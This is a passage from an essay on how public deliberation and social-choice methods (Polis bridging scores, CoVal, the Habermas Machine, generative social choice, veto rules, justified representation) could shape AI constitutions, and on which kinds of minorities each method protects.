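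Meta has used discussion instead of voting on statements. Its second Community Forum on AI put people from several countries into 166 small groups, with a control group in each country. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, people who used AI and people who didn't had more similar attitudes afterwards. This is evidence that discussion can narrow disagreement, but the forum did not produce rules for training a model.

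OpenAI's 2025 exercise, in which about 1,000 people ranked answers to difficult prompts, went further because it led to proposed changes to the Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises what happened to the main ones:

| What the proposal concerned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified that the model may produce it |
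| Political content tailored to particular people | Kept its restrictions, despite substantial support for relaxing them |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred the change, pending more research and product work |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for resisting the second change, because participants judged only one answer to one user at a time. A message written to persuade a single voter may look harmless, but the same service offered to millions of people could become a tool for mass manipulation. However, OpenAI had designed the exercise that way, and the participants' answers would have been harder to set aside if it had told them about this risk.

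OpenAI also worked only on preferences that participants broadly shared, which it identified without a bridging score, and left their disagreements for later research. The researcher who proposed changes by hand sometimes did better than the automated system. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the system missed. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate, because people can't easily see how it produced the result.

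### Keeping the disagreements

OpenAI then published more of the participants' responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for judging the answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the AI should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could add their own. Unlike Polis votes, these ratings record how much people care about each criterion.

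The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, even when they contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include its Islamic context, while others wanted no moral or religious commentary. CoVal-core includes neither request. Its criteria for that prompt are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

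Selecting by average rating protects minorities less than GAC does. If 14 people rate a criterion +8 and three rate it −10, the average is +4.8. Under GAC, the three could keep the score low if they formed their own opinion group. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria predicted the group's overall ranking better, putting about 75% of the pairs in the right order. That gap is to be expected when people disagree, since a score can match the average opinion and still be wrong about many individuals.

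Hitzig and colleagues also scored five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which generally met about two of the four core criteria. They stress that a higher score isn't always better, because participants' wishes can conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. They offer CoVal as a way to diagnose how models behave, not as rules for models to follow.

### Whether any of this binds a model

*Positive Alignment* (2026) calls initiatives of this kind the clearest existing routes from public deliberation to a model's behaviour. But none of the developers' accounts describes a public result that the company had to adopt.

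When Anthropic published the 2023 results, Claude still relied on the constitution that the company's employees had written. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to help train a deployed model, but its 2026 constitution doesn't mention the exercise. OpenAI's participants had more visible influence, since the company said it would put some of their changes into the next version of the Model Spec. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes at higher levels of authority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. In March 2026, OpenAI still described collective alignment as a feedback mechanism it was investing in.

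*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. This slightly understates OpenAI's changes, although the company kept the final say over them.

Beltoft and colleagues argue that a model commissioned by a government would have a public mandate, which would give its constitution a democratic legitimacy that a commercial developer can't claim. They propose repeated rounds in which people draft, test, criticise and revise the constitution. The 2023 exercise had only one round of public input, and the people who rated the finished model came from a different recruitment platform.

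## Consensus statements written by language models

Polis can only score statements that people submit. In the earlier example on political persuasion, one participant wrote that an AI should never try to change how someone votes, and another that it should argue for a side on request. If neither statement wins broad support, Polis can't suggest a compromise. A language model could read both and write "The AI may argue for a side when asked, but must admit that it is doing so and then give the best opposing case." This gives each participant part of what they wanted and settles whether the AI may argue at all. Legislators similarly amend bills to win over opponents.

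A model could also write the three-part package from the logrolling example, in which each group accepts two small losses for one large gain. It would need to know what each group cares about most, which people can explain in a paragraph but can't show by clicking "agree".

### Drafting for a small group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of drafting at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, divided them into small groups and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model called Chinchilla then generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on participants' ratings to predict from a person's written opinion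 how strongly that person would agree with each candidate.

The software then combined the predictions into one score for each candidate:

score = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is a person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied people. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average of the predictions. As α approaches 1, the score approaches their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n predictions. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest prediction. The last two cases resemble GAC and the lowest approval rate, respectively, but apply to individuals instead of opinion groups.

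| Predicted agreement of five people | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Lowest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first candidate wins when α is 0 or 1, and the second wins when α is 2 or more. In the experiments, however, changing the formula made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest this was because the statements with the best average already took account of minority views.

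Participants preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. About half the questions divided the group, and in 41% of those cases the model wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers also secretly left some people's opinions out of what the model read. Those people agreed with the statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The model was therefore responding to the opinions it read, not just writing something generally appealing.

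A randomly chosen example shows how a statement can win agreement without conceding much. One participant wanted lower speed limits, a second wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement was that current limits are appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. It included some of the arguments for lower limits but not the proposals to lower them.

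### How the Habermas Machine works

DeepMind's next system added a vote and a round of criticism. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each spend five minutes writing an opinion. One model drafts candidate statements and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The first model revises the statement using the critiques, and the group ranks the new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

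The 2022 system treated one person's score of 6 as equal to another's. Rankings avoid this, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that they give people less reason to exaggerate. But rankings don't show how strongly people feel.

The voting rule must also handle near-identical drafts. Suppose three people prefer draft A and two prefer draft B, and the model produces three versions of A. If only first choices counted, A's supporters might each vote for a different version, and B would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine compares drafts in pairs, so every version of A beats B by three to two.

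### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length.

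Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in how well they included the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs who wrote without a round of criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional.

Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version over the first draft between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked a text more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine revised some statements without seeing the critiques. Participants preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

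Groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the percentages of members on the majority and minority sides grew by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so this is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

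When groups preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged about as much as when they preferred the machine's. This suggests that the quality of a statement matters more than who wrote it.

The researchers repeated the process with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

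### How much weight dissenters received

To see whether minorities influenced the text, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. If the average majority opinion is at 0 and the average minority opinion is at 1, a statement at 0.29 gives the minority 29% of the weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave them the same share of the weight. After the critiques, their share rose to 36%.

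Tessler and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the machine avoids the "tyranny" of the majority. At 36%, the text is still much closer to the majority's view, and the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did. The measure also tracks how a text sounds, so a statement can move towards dissenters by mentioning their worries while rejecting what they asked for. The study does show that critiques help. In Polis, by contrast, a participant who dislikes a statement can vote against it or submit another, but can't get it rewritten.

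Dissenters also depend on the model to predict their rankings accurately. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* compares the model's mistakes to a confusing ballot paper and warns that models may misread people who write in non-standard English. One remedy would be to show people their predicted rankings and let them correct errors.

### Newer models and larger groups

The Habermas Machine used a version of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022. Extra training on human ratings let it outperform Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that the researchers had only given instructions. Newer models would probably write better drafts, and later designs also change the process:

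- *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the writing itself. The software searches through possible continuations of the text for the one that is best for the least satisfied participant.
- *Habermolt* (2026) gives each participant an AI representative that deliberates for them, because people have limited time to read drafts and return with comments. This saves time, but people then have even less contact with the text.
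- *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tried newer models as facilitators of live group discussions about charity. People felt about equally heard with and without one, with average scores of 4.4 and 4.5.

An AI constitution would need input from far more than five people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could check the text at every stage. But a minority with one or two members at each table would have to influence many statements for its views to appear in the final one. The essay also warns that statements for large groups could become short and bland.

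Asking a model to summarise everyone at once has problems too. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They collected 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

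Every model represented the self-described minority less well, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find people with unusual arguments, such as one who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most models represented these people less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

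These gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters. The study also compared models only with each other, not with human summarisers, who may overlook the same people. Still, the bias was consistent. It needn't conflict with the Habermas Machine results, because the models in this study wrote a single summary and people whose views were missing had no chance to object.

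### Writing several statements instead of one

A group with deep disagreements may have no single statement that represents everyone well. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to write a set of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. The statements can contradict each other.

Suppose 100 people need five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, by trying to make the 20th-highest rating as high as possible. The process assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the search with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

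If the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, this process guarantees a form of justified representation. No 20 people can all rate some missing statement at 5 or above while all rating their assigned statements below 5. If 20 such people existed, all of them would still have been available in the round when the process assigned the first of them, so the missing statement would have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The process chose the statement with the highest such rating, so everyone it assigned in that round must have rated their statement at least 5. This contradicts the assumption that the first person rated theirs below 5. The same argument works for any other rating.

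Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy with 100 Americans. Three of the five resulting statements supported legal abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort but supported legality in cases of hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements and matched 20 people to each statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 did, so most of the success didn't depend on the more elaborate process.

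*Generative Social Choice* fixed the number of statements at five, regardless of their length. Its sequel, which has the same main title (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), instead limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, giving each view a sentence of the same length would make opinion look evenly divided. Under the sequel's rule, the larger group gets 90% of the words.

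They also prove how far the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. With 100 people and 100 words, ten people who agree can normally claim a ten-word statement. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible one, a group needs 20 people to be sure of getting that statement or one it likes as much. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis consultation in Kentucky, the method did better than simpler ones, but GPT-4o both wrote the statements and scored people's satisfaction with them, and no participants rated the results.

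A set of conflicting statements represents disagreement more accurately than one consensus text, but it doesn't determine how a chatbot should behave. Someone still has to choose between the statements, negotiate a compromise or let the rules vary. Boehmer and colleagues accept this and say their work should at most inform political decisions.

### Agreeing with a text and being bound by it

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could endorse a statement on asylum without changing anybody's right to asylum. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, even if they don't fully share its view. Perceived fairness could be a good reason to accept a decision, but the participants weren't being asked to accept one. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous and use it to justify actions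 that the group never approved.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a 2025 letter to *Science* that participants may have thought the Habermas Machine more objective than it was because they misunderstood its design, according to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. Habermas objected to the use of his name and said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that the tool gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. Participants never speak to each other, and the software decides which drafts they see.

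A legislative drafter, like the model, writes text for other people to approve, but takes instructions from a politician who can send it back. Members then bargain over the clauses, knowing what will happen if the bill fails, and any member who dislikes a clause can withhold a vote that the sponsor needs. Participants who dislike the model's draft can only criticise it and rank it low, and the group can adopt it anyway. If the rule turns out badly, voters can remove the legislators who passed it, but not the participants, the model or the company that ran the exercise.

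The machine has one advantage over a legislature. It reads an opinion from every participant and gives each participant an equal vote, whereas legislators may never hear from most of the people a clause affects. An exercise could keep this advantage by having a model write the drafts and leaving the final decision to people who know it will take effect.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that could make such a decision. After three months of training, the council would choose three AI constitutions from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. AI companies would have to train their models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that set this condition. The council would not write its own constitutions, but it could later amend those it chose,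 for example if advances in AI made one inadequate. Its members would not have to face voters, and a company willing to give up the contracts could ignore their decision.

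## Which minorities each method protects

A procedure can protect one kind of minority and fail another. Four kinds matter when people choose rules for an AI:

- A bloc votes alike on many questions and differently from everyone else. Speakers of a minority language might do this in an exercise about language and culture.
- A scattered minority has members inside larger groups. Blind people, for example, probably vote like their neighbours on most questions about chatbots.
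- An intense minority cares far more than other people about a single issue. Parents of a child with a severe nut allergy might care very much how a chatbot handles recipes and have ordinary views on everything else.
- An absent minority has to live with the rules but takes no part in choosing them, like most foreign users of an American chatbot.

These kinds overlap, since blind people may also feel intensely about accessibility.

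American constitutional lawyers have worried mostly about blocs, which a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) called "discrete and insular minorities". Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, argued that this was the wrong focus because concentrated groups bargain fairly well once they can vote. In his view, the groups with too little influence for their numbers are often diffuse, like women, or anonymous, like gay people at the time, or both, like the poor. Bridging has a similar bias towards blocs, because the score can protect a group only if the software identifies it.

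### Fifty people inside a larger group

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a Polis exercise, and the software sorts 600 of them into group A and 400 into group B. Someone submits the statement "The AI should answer with a picture whenever it can." Fifty members of A are blind, and all of them reject it. The other 550 members of A accept it, as do 95% of B.

| How the software groups people | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement among the fifty | GAC |
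|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifty are part of A | 551/602 = 0.915 | 381/402 = 0.948 | not counted separately | 0.87 |
| The fifty are their own group | 551/552 = 0.998 | 381/402 = 0.948 | 1/52 = 0.019 | 0.02 |

With the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's exercise, the statement passes easily in the first case and fails badly in the second, even though nobody has changed their vote and the rule would do the same harm to blind users in both. The scores would also be the same if the fifty could see and just found pictures annoying.

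Whether opponents can block the statement depends less on their number than on whether they form their own group. If they are part of group A, 141 of them could reject the statement and it would still pass. Five would be enough to block it in a group of their own, because their estimated agreement would be 1/7 and the GAC could not exceed that value (about 0.14).

Polis's designers wanted small groups to be noticed. In a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of public conversations, a speaker recalls the designer explaining that a group of five would still appear as a circle beside a group of tens of thousands. The speaker also describes a supermajority rule for two groups. A statement needs support equal in number to the larger group plus half the smaller one, which comes to 80% when the groups split 60–40 and 90% when they split 80–20. No statement can pass without support from at least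 half of the smaller group, but the rule does not protect a minority inside either group. The picture statement, with 93% support, would pass.

### Who gets a group of their own

Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements together. A bloc that disagrees with everyone else on thirty statements will probably form its own group, but fifty people who reject one statement and otherwise vote like the rest of group A will almost certainly stay in A. The method therefore tends to miss scattered and intense minorities, however badly a rule would affect them. It can also miss blocs, because the software never reports more than five groups. If a population contains six distinct blocs, at least two will be placed in the same group.

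A minority can't check whether the software has overlooked it. Gelauff couldn't reproduce Polis's groups from its exported data, because the exports leave out the intermediate groupings. The minority could analyze the votes itself, but that would produce another grouping and wouldn't show whether the original was sound.

Small groups may also struggle to get their statements seen. A sighted participant may well pass on a statement about screen readers, and the software is much less likely to show statements that get many passes. Under the formula Gelauff found in Polis's code, a statement with ten passes gets 1/121 of the weight of an otherwise similar statement with ten disagreements. Polis also doesn't tell participants when a moderator rejects their statements.

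Other bridging measures depend on clustering in the same way. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a measure called coverage, the share of factions whose average rating of a statement reaches a set level. Each faction counts equally, whatever its size, but the factions come from a version of Polis's clustering. The picture statement would cover two factions out of two if the fifty were part of A, and two out of three if they formed their own faction.

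### Four minorities under four methods

| Minority | Majority vote | Vote trading | Entrenched rights | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc | Loses if the rest unite | Helps if others need its votes | Strong if a right covers the group | Can block statements if the software finds it |
| Scattered | Loses | Weak, as few legislators depend on it | One member can sue | Usually hidden |
| Intense | Loses | Its best chance | Helps only if a right covers the issue | Usually hidden |
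| Absent | Has no vote | Has nothing to trade | Helps if the law lets outsiders sue | Has no effect on the score |

Minorities that vote as a bloc gain the most from bridging. Group B could lose every majority vote 600 to 400, but it can keep any statement's GAC close to zero by rejecting it. In a legislature, it would need either a right or a divided majority to get the same protection.

However, having their own group lets the fifty blind participants block the picture statement but doesn't help them pass one of their own, because the other groups still have to agree. Suppose they propose that the AI should describe every picture in words, and 40% of everyone else agrees. The GAC is 0.18 if the fifty are part of A and 0.16 if they have their own group. Courts, too, are better at blocking laws than at enforcing entitlements. Vote trading can do more to help a minority get what it proposes,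 if others need its votes.

Scattered minorities do badly in most procedures that count votes. In a legislature elected by district, blind voters may be a small part of every district, so no member's seat depends on them. A right is more useful to them because they don't have to organise to use it. One blind person can bring a case, and the ruling will cover the rest.

A minority that cares intensely about an issue needs a way to trade influence on other issues for more influence on that one. Legislators can do this by trading votes, and storable votes let individuals do it without a trading partner. The parents of children with nut allergies can do neither in Polis. A right to safety might protect them, but many intense concerns aren't covered by any right.

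An absent minority can't vote, trade or affect a bridging score. It can sometimes sue, as the rejected applicants for Swiss citizenship did, but a user in Kenya would have little hope of challenging an American company's rules on how its chatbot discusses religion. Legislators may still speak up for people who can't vote for them, and participants in a bridging exercise can speak up for absent people if they know about the problem.

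### Looking harder for hidden groups

Defenders of bridging could answer that these are faults in the clustering. Organisers could allow more groups, or follow Gelauff's advice and analyse the votes again after the exercise closes. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that Community Notes take account of both divides they found among raters, but they leave open what standard a note would then have to meet. The rule would be stricter than it is now if a note needed agreement across both divides, and looser if agreement across either were enough.

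Better clustering would help some blocs that the software currently misses, but not the fifty, who differ from the rest of A on only one statement. To find them, the software would have to group people by their votes on that statement. If it did that for every statement, each one with opponents would have a group united against it, and nothing controversial could pass. Bridging needs a way to distinguish a minority from people who happen to disagree, and votes alone don't provide one.

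### A veto that depends on size

One way around this is to let any set of people act as a group but limit how much they can block. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops rules of this kind. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they approve. The rule then returns every option that society should accept, which could be all of them or none, and someone chooses among those later.

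The simplest rule is a support threshold, which accepts any option that a fixed share of people approve. Dong and colleagues prove that, given a few basic fairness conditions, only threshold rules accept or reject each option independently of the others. But a threshold counts a united minority the same way as scattered people with mild objections. If the threshold is half, no minority can block an option by itself.

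One measure of a minority's protection is veto power, the share of options that a group of a given size can block whatever everyone else does. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed making veto power proportional to the group's size, so that a united fifth of the population can block the fifth of the options it likes least. He showed that if groups had more veto power than this, every option could be blocked.

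In Dong and colleagues' version, a group of s people out of n can block an option if two conditions hold:

- none of them approves the option
- there is a set containing more than 1 − s/n of all the options that every one of them prefers to it.

Fifty people out of 1,000 can block an option if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 95% of the options. If there are 100 options and the fifty agree on which are worst, they can block the bottom four. They can't block the fifth from the bottom because it has exactly 95 options above it, and they need more than 95.

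The veto therefore helps small groups only when the list is long. With ten options, a group needs more than a tenth of the population to block even its worst option, so the fifty can't block any. With two options, it needs more than half, which is majority rule. Anthropic's exercise had 275 statements, so 5% of its participants could have blocked their 13 worst statements if they agreed on which those were, but hardly anyone could rank 275 statements.

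An option that almost nobody approves can also survive under proportional veto if its opponents don't agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues fix this with the approval-weighted veto core, which calculates a group's blocking share by dividing its size by the number of people who approve the option, instead of by the whole population. The picture statement has 930 supporters, so the fifty have a blocking share of 50/930, or 5.4%, and could block it if it were among their worst five options out of 100. If it had 600 supporters, their share would be 8.3%, and they could block it if it were among their worst eight. If fewer than half the population approved it, its opponents would outnumber its supporters and could always block it.

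The guaranteed veto power of a united group is then s/(n − s), because in the worst case everyone outside the group approves the option.

| Size of the group | Threshold of half | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 67% |

GAC offers no such guarantee. A united group can block every statement it rejects, far more than its share, if the software identifies it as a group, but otherwise it may be unable to block any. A group can also lose this power when other people vote differently, because their votes help determine where the software draws the boundaries between groups.

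### How often the simpler rules fail

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. In CoVal, the OpenAI dataset, participants ranked four AI answers and could flag any as unacceptable. The second dataset was computer-generated, and the third came from surveys about real political elections. The last two used simulated choices. One simulated how 301 people would rank 100 imaginary kidney patients, based on the priorities those people had stated. The other treated 137 countries as voters on policies for self-driving cars and estimated their preferences from an online experiment called the Moral Machine.

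| Data | Cases | Threshold of half accepted an option that proportional veto would block | Proportional veto accepted an option that fewer than half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted rule never failed in either way, as the proofs guaranteed. The tests are more useful as evidence that the simpler rules fail in practice. In about one CoVal case in six, a threshold of half overrode a minority with a proportional claim to a veto.

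Those were large minorities, though. With four answers to choose from, only a group of more than a quarter of the participants can block even its least favourite, so the CoVal result is not evidence about smaller groups like the fifty. The zero for political elections may also be weak evidence, because many voters in those surveys ranked only their favourites, which hides any shared dislike. Dong and colleagues recommend also asking people about their least preferred options.

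The approval-weighted rule suits both blocs and scattered minorities, since a minority's members only have to agree on what they like least. It suits intense minorities less well, because a ranking shows which option someone puts last, but not whether that option would ruin them or only irritate them. People could also exaggerate their dislikes to gain blocking power, but Dong and colleagues assume they don't. Like bridging, a veto can only remove options.

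### Reserved seats

Organisers can also name the groups that deserve protection before anyone votes. If they had listed blind users as a group, the GAC of the picture statement would have been 0.02 from the start. They could recruit extra members of small groups too. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a minority that makes up 1% of the population, which is too few to show the range of opinion within that minority.

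Some decisions in Northern Ireland's Assembly need support from both unionists and nationalists, but not from members who register as "other". After the 2022 election there were 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others, by the count in the Royal Irish Academy's *Much more than meh*. If all 37 unionists oppose such a decision, they can block it even if the remaining 53 members want it, whereas the two named groups can pass one that all 18 others oppose.

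In *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong*, the Alliance Party complains that the system effectively ignores members who are neither unionist nor nationalist. The party has an obvious interest, as it held 17 of those 18 seats, but the arithmetic supports the complaint. There was good reason to give unionists and nationalists a veto each, since they were the two sides of a violent conflict, but the same design leaves a fifth of the Assembly's members with less power because they belong to neither side.

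When few members of a minority take part, recruiting more of them matters more than the voting rule. X publishes 7.8% of Greek Community Notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the typical Greek note gets about half as many ratings as the typical note worldwide. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment. Most of the shortfall therefore came from having too few raters, and Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more people in the languages the system reaches least.

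Reserved seats and recruitment both rely on organisers knowing which groups to look for. Organisers would probably think of blind users and speakers of minority languages, but they would be less likely to think of parents of children with allergies.

### Several statements instead of one

A final approach considers the list of selected statements as a whole. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes how a list of popular statements can shut out a very large minority. If 51% of people support one set of statements and 49% support another, the most popular statements all come from the first set. Polis also picks out statements typical of each group, but Halpern and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee.

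Justified representation protects any large enough group whose members all approve the same statement. If n people vote and the organisers select k statements, a group of at least n/k people qualifies, and at least one of its members must approve a selected statement. Anthropic's exercise had 1,002 participants and ended with 75 principles, so a group of 14 would have qualified. The rule covers every such group, so it doesn't require clustering the participants.

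The guarantee requires only one satisfied member in each group of 14 that agrees on a statement, but it gives larger groups more. If fifty people all approve the same statement, every set of 14 among them must include someone who approves a selected statement, so at most 13 of the fifty can end up with nothing they approve.

The rule still permits very uneven lists. Suppose a list has ten places, and 60 people approve one set of ten statements while 40 approve another set. Nine statements from the first set and one from the second would satisfy justified representation. A stricter version, extended justified representation, would require at least four from the second set, because the 40 are four times the minimum group size and agree on at least four statements.

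Approval rates alone can't show which lists meet the standard. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, half the people approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. All three statements have 50% support, but a list of two has to include statement 1, or half the people will approve nothing on it. The organisers can discover this only if the same people vote on more than one of the statements. That is difficult in Polis exercises with many statements. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, participants voted on about 5% of the statements on average. Halpern and colleagues therefore propose using earlier votes to choose which statements each new participant sees.

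*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* tested the standard on ten questions about campus protests, selecting eight comments for each from data collected on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. When comments were selected only for bridging across left, centre and right, 15% of participants approved of none of them, and the selection met the standard on only five of the ten questions. Enforcing the standard reduced that share to 4% and lowered the bridging score only slightly. The score without the requirement was on average 1.06 times the score with it.

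A program that ignored the votes and scored comments on their wording, for qualities such as respect and curiosity, met the standard every time. One explanation in the paper is that such qualities appeal to a wider range of people than three political labels can describe.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more selection rules on six questions about protest, with 105 to 307 participants each. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Bridging did better than popularity but usually worse than rules designed to guarantee representation, especially for lists of two or three statements. On longer lists, a rule that covered the widest range of opinion sometimes beat justified representation. Bridging was best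 at finding statements that every political group could accept.

Hafid and colleagues proposed one of the winning rules themselves. It assigns an equal number of people to each selected statement, so that two very popular statements can't count as representing everyone, and it avoids selecting near-duplicates. Their data came from the same Remesh collection as the earlier study, and software had predicted many of the votes, so the two studies are not independent. But they found the same pattern in a British online assembly with no missing votes. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by Polis's own summary.

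This is good evidence that bridging isn't the best way to make a short list representative, but weaker evidence about an AI constitution. *Generative Social Choice* treats each statement as a person's whole view of a topic, so approving one statement is a good sign that the person is represented. A principle in a constitution covers only one aspect of a model's behaviour. The fifty blind participants would count as represented if they approved "The AI should tell the truth", even if the next principle required it to answer in pictures.

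An organiser could combine the two protections by using justified representation to choose the list and letting groups veto statements. The fifty could then block the picture statement and would also have a claim to a statement they approve. But the two protections can conflict, because the only statement that represents one group may be one another group can block.

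## Moral conflict with no common ground

Bridging depends on finding a statement that opposed groups will support, and on some questions there may be none. People who think abortion kills a child and people who think the decision belongs to the woman can agree on many related matters, such as better housing for young mothers, without getting closer to a rule on abortion. A country still needs that rule, and a company needs one for how its chatbot responds when a user asks where to find a clinic.

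### Consensus, compromise and coexistence

In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, Gutmann and Thompson (2013) distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a consensus, the sides set aside what divides them and adopt something they all believe in, perhaps for different reasons. In a compromise, each side gives up something it values because the deal still leaves it better off than no deal would. The sides continue to disagree, and the text of the agreement usually contains pieces of both positions.

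Sides that can't reach consensus or compromise may still coexist, each following its own rule in its own territory or its own life. For example, people may disagree about whether a chatbot should argue for one side of a political question when a user asks it to. They might reach a consensus that it shouldn't invent facts. A compromise might let it argue for one side if it then gives the other side's best case. Under coexistence, each user would choose a setting.

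Gutmann and Thompson think American politicians spend too much effort looking for common ground. Nearly everyone agrees that the tax system needs reform, but they disagree when someone proposes specific terms. The 1986 tax reform passed because it closed loopholes that favoured the wealthy, as liberals wanted, and cut the top rates, as conservatives wanted.

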